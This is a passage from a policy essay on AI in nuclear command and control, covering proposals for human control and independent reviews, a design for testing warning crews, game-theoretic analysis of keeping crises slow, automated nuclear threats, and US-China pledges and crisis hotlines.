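Other proposals concern how governments approve and inspect such systems. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project of the same name with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear powers. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026), Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association,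 proposed physically disconnecting early-warning AI from launch systems and keeping AI-assisted software out of nuclear target selection. He has also called for independent audits. A hurried president could still approve what the AI suggests, even if disconnection prevented it from launching anything itself.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* comes closer to addressing hurried approval. It proposes a standard assessment for AI in NC3, written jointly by Strategic Command, several Pentagon offices and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The assessment would cover how often a system invents information, whether attacks on it expose security flaws, and how it performs with operators who are "tired, distracted, or under pressure". A drawback is that Strategic Command would help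 write and run the assessment, then use the systems that passed.

Fail-safe reviews would bring in outsiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that these reviews must now cover AI, partly because reviewers could previously assume that a system behaves largely as designed. Independent reviewers could also check whether crews use a pause that the manual requires, which a test before purchase can't show.

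### A test a ministry could run

A defence ministry could compare crews with no tool, crews whose tool leads with a recommendation, and crews whose tool puts the evidence first. The crews should be real warning officers and officials, and some sessions should start at four in the morning, when Colonel Odom got his call. Each crew would face both simulated attacks and false alarms, with ten minutes to decide in some cases and a day in others.

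The designers would plant errors in the incoming data, such as one satellite's alarm appearing under two names, so that crews without a tool could also catch them. They would then measure three things.

- **Decision quality.** A crew can make a reckless choice and be lucky. Because the designers know how likely an attack is on the evidence available at each minute, they can score the expected loss from a decision instead of its outcome. They would have to fix the values of W and D, the losses from acting on a false alarm and from failing to act on a real one, before the test.
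- **Minutes spent deliberating.** Two people would independently listen to the recordings and count only the time spent weighing evidence, alternatives and consequences. Waiting for a phone to connect wouldn't count.
- **Errors caught.** This is the share of planted errors that a crew notices before it acts. The ministry should also count the correct warnings that crews reject, or a tool that makes people distrust everything will look excellent.

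Each crew could try all three conditions, but on different days and in random order, since the alien experiment suggests that habits formed under time pressure carry over. A further condition could present the AI's advice as a human analyst's, a comparison Kahn and colleagues included in their aircraft experiment. That would show whether crews defer to machines in particular or to anyone who sounds expert.

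The ministry would need about 93 planted errors in each condition to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share of errors caught. If every crew met two errors per condition, that would take 47 crews, and perhaps more, because a crew that catches one error is more likely to catch the next. Repeating the test with the same crews six months later would show whether they had started to click through the questions without thinking.

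The ministry should also decide in advance how many real warnings it is willing to miss to catch one more false alarm. Suppose the evidence-first tool doubled the number of errors caught but led crews to reject one real warning in twenty. A country with submarines safely at sea might be more willing to accept that than one that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike.

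## Would rival states agree to keep a crisis slow?

A government can make its own officers pause, but pausing is riskier if a rival's officers don't. Nuclear powers have found it fairly easy to agree that people should control nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the United States and China also promised new ways to talk in an emergency. None of these agreements gives leaders a minimum time to decide. A simple game helps explain why.

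### The fear of being slower

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to be slow or fast in a crisis. A slow country waits for a second sensor and keeps its forces at normal readiness. A fast one raises its alert and prepares to fire on the first warning. The numbers in the table are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each box.

| | B is slow | B is fast |
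|---|---|---|
| A is slow | 4, 4 | 1, x |
| A is fast | x, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would rather be slow together than fast together, and the worst outcome for each is to be slow while the other is fast. Whether each would stay slow if the other did depends on x, the value to a country of being fast while its rival is slow.

If x is 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by being fast whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if B is slow, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. B reasons the same way, so both are fast and get 2. If x is 3, it is an assurance game. A country that expects its rival to be slow does better by being slow too, and goes fast only if it fears that its rival will. With these numbers, A should be slow if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to be slow.

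The value of x depends mostly on the weapons. It could exceed 4 if a first strike might destroy most of the rival's arsenal. It is lower if the rival has submarines safely at sea, because the rival would still retaliate. The United States and Russia both have such submarines, so they probably face an assurance problem.

It is harder to judge whether the United States and China would agree to keep a crisis slow. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, on course for around 1,500 by 2035. Because China's force is smaller, its planners have more reason than American ones to fear losing most of it in a first strike. The two governments may therefore have different incentives, if one sees an advantage in moving faster than its rival while the other only fears being slower.

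In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs inspection and a penalty for cheating, which is usually that the other side stops cooperating too. When x is 5, cheating gains one point now and loses two points in every later round, so cooperation can last if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. This penalty may work for years of exercises, alert levels and software purchases, but it works badly in a nuclear crisis because there may be no later round.

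An assurance game requires no penalty, because nobody wants to cheat a partner who is certain to be slow. Each country must be confident that the other will be slow, though, and a promise adds less confidence than one might hope. A country that plans to be fast still prefers a slow rival (3 points instead of 2), so it would also promise to be slow. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990, and CIA analysts had reached much the same conclusion in 1961 about reassuring phone calls.

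Governments can do better by acting in ways that a fast country would avoid, such as keeping missile submarines far from the rival's coast. They can also make being the slower side less dangerous by protecting their forces better. If that raised the result of being slow alone from 1 to 1.8, A could reasonably choose to be slow even if it saw only a 17 percent chance that B would do the same.

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on hardware. Satellites can photograph bombers on a runway, but nobody outside a command post can tell how long a warning tool makes officers wait, and an engineer could change that delay overnight. An agreement to slow crises will therefore probably have to cover ships, aircraft and warheads, even if concern about AI motivates it.

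### Threats that nobody can call off

Some governments might want a fast, automatic system to frighten an opponent. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make such a threat more believable, because the opponent can't count on a leader backing out if a computer will launch the weapons.

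The Soviet Union built something partly like this, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer. It was defensive, meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead, and some American writers want the United States to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about an aggressor.

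In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and the general public considered a scenario in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down.

Members of parliament are closer to the real decision than the online volunteers usually surveyed. But the respondents only had to read that the system was automatic. A real government would have to convince its enemy that it really was automatic and had no hidden off switch. That might mean revealing some of the government's most secret software, and it is hard to picture a general staff agreeing to that.

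The bigger problem with a threat that nobody can call off is that a false alarm could trigger it. When American warning systems gave false alarms in 1979 and 1980, people checked other sensors and called off the alerts. Suppose an automated system launches when its sensors report that NATO has crossed the line, and each sensor gives a false report on 1 percent of nights, as in the earlier example.

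| What triggers a launch | Chance of a mistaken launch in a 30-night standoff |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 26% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.3% |
| Two sensors, when one false alarm in ten fools both | 3.2% |

A government might accept such a risk because the risk is part of what frightens the opponent. Schelling described this kind of bargaining in 1960 as "the threat that leaves something to chance". But a leader who keeps control can reduce the danger when the opponent hesitates or the alarm looks wrong. An automated system with no off switch would keep both countries in full danger for the whole standoff. Automating a threat also gives a government an advantage only if its opponent doesn't do the same, because if both do, neither can back down.

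An automated threat has to be public to work, because a rival must know about it, so a government that wants to use one for bargaining has to admit that it no longer has a person in control. Official pledges to keep humans in control therefore have some value even without inspectors, since a government couldn't make the threat without openly breaking its pledge.

### What governments have promised

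Several nuclear powers have made pledges of this kind.

| Date | Who | What they promised or called for |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and caution when using AI in nuclear command |
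| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, by the American account | Human involvement in any major military operation |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States | A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks |

More than 110 countries voted for the 2025 UN resolution, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The American vote looks odd given the 2022 pledge, but the government presumably objected to the UN taking up its nuclear command system rather than to the principle. A resolution on autonomous weapons, a subject less directly tied to nuclear command, drew wider support, from 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

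The latest promise between Washington and Beijing is the vaguest. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then only of "major military actions". The difference matters because most of the automated fighting that might start a larger war would consist of small actions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

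Trump, Xi and Putin also met that day. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

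None of these pledges mentions time. A president who approves an AI's recommendation after ten seconds has kept the promise that Biden and Xi made, as has one who first argues with advisers for two days. Bessent's version would also allow the 20 seconds of human attention per target that the Israeli officer described.

The 2022 wording goes further than the others because it covers "informing" a decision. A system that sent an AI's assessment to the president with no analyst in between would seem to break it. Governments could build on this by promising not to launch on a computer-generated warning alone, or to wait for a second kind of sensor whenever its report can arrive before the deadline. In 1980 the US Joint Chiefs adopted a similar rule for moving forces. A rival couldn't check that officers were following such a promise, but the officers could cite it when someone pressed them to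 hurry.

### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

A crisis also moves more slowly if each side can ask the other what is happening before it acts. The United States and the Soviet Union had the hotline for this. The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence officials in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how American attempts to make contact have gone.

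| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
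| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US Air Force shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

The silence is partly due to the risk that a Chinese officer who talked directly to a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Some of the silence may therefore be deliberation, but the Americans waiting for an answer can't tell it from preparation for an attack.

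Chinese strategists also write about a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would give away. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't risk being as open as a militarily stronger power, and Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

Freeman and McFarland's title refers to the objection that a hotline is like a seatbelt for a speeding driver. On this account, Chinese leaders think American forces would operate more boldly near China if they could rely on a phone call to resolve an accident.

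Suppose, as an invented example, that the American and Chinese militaries have 100 risky encounters a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious clash. If a hotline halves the risk of each encounter but leads to more of them, clashes become more likely only if the number of encounters more than doubles. With 150 encounters, the yearly chance of a clash would still fall by about a quarter. But China could reasonably object to 50 more encounters near its coast, even if each one were safer. Freeman and McFarland report that experts attribute to Beijing the view that a hotline would encourage more American patrols, but they give no evidence that patrols did increase after a hotline agreement.

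The success in 2020 is the most relevant case for a nuclear crisis, because it is the one in which Beijing thought an attack might be coming. The CIA had expected leaders to discount a plain assurance of peaceful intentions, yet this one seems to have worked. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts helped by telling the Pentagon beforehand what was worrying the Chinese. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that Beijing may answer a call when it worries more about misreading it than about rewarding the other side for making it.

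A written channel might suit the Chinese system better than a telephone. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal for a text-only line by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks. An officer could confirm that a message had arrived without formally replying. Beijing could then take the time it needed, and Washington would know that someone had the message.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, a channel for AI-related incidents, and a promise by the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese wording on AI, which is almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither government gave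 much detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though it quoted a Chinese analyst who thought the working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable.

Military officials then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said they had talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that two weeks later the militaries held separate talks in Shanghai on safety at sea and in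 the air, where they reviewed how well each side was following existing rules for encounters.

The US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents was moving slowly. The South China Morning Post attributed the delay to disagreement inside the US administration, according to a Russian news report, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). This suggests that Beijing is not the only side that delays such agreements. The two governments had hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but neither Bessent's account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a signature or the meeting of the AI dialogue that was due that month.

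The proposals for new channels would help at different times.

| Proposal | When it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents channel | Soon after a country's own AI causes trouble | No announced staff or procedure |
| Standing AI dialogue | Months before a crisis | Too slow to use during one |
| CATALINK | During a crisis, if ordinary networks fail | Rival governments would have to adopt it |

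Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving their own AI models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a rule about whom to wake, an officer in Beijing who received a warning at night might wait for instructions, as Chinese officials have done before.

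In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues for regular contact between the two governments. Talks would let officials agree in advance on what counts as an incident and practise sending alerts. But they would be easy to cancel, since China usually suspends military contacts when relations get worse.

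The same institute is developing CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system. It is meant to link several governments, so it could cover a crisis involving more than two nuclear powers. Its main advantage is durability, because a hotline is useless if the first attacks cut the cables. But it couldn't make a government answer, and unanswered calls have so far been the bigger problem between Washington and Beijing.

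### When machines act before the message arrives

All these channels depend on people to read and answer messages. Email is faster than the teletype of 1967, but someone still has to translate the message and a leader has to decide what it means. Suppose two countries' drones and defences each respond to the other's last move within a minute. If a message takes eight minutes to reach anyone who can stop them, they could make eight moves before it arrives.

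A channel can help in that situation only if each side has already limited what its machines may do without an order. For example, automated defences could shoot down incoming drones and missiles but leave an officer to decide whether to attack the ship or base that launched them. A country that waited would still be defending itself, so being the slower side would be less dangerous. In the game, this raises the payoff for being the only side to go slow.

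Both sides would also need to keep automated cyber tools out of each other's early-warning and nuclear command networks. In a crisis, a radar that goes silent can look like the start of an attack, and an explanation that software had silenced it by mistake might arrive after the alert had gone out. A separate limit would require people to check any automated alarm from a conventional battle before it could raise the readiness of nuclear forces.

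Under these limits, a commander who can't immediately hit the launcher may face a second wave from it, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating will want to lift the restriction early. The limits would be easier to keep for a few minutes than for a few days. A few minutes may be enough for a first message to arrive, but not for Beijing to settle on a reply.

Software could speed up the simplest messages. If a drone went out of control, its owner's system could send a standard notice within seconds, and the other side's system could acknowledge it automatically. The other side's leaders would still have to decide whether to believe it. The CIA's analysts thought leaders would believe a warning about a single stray missile, but a cyber intrusion or a swarm of drones is a much more plausible way to start a war than a single missile, and an attacker might well call it an accident.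 The notice would be more convincing if it included the drone's position and a code for disabling it, because an attacker would be reluctant to hand those over.
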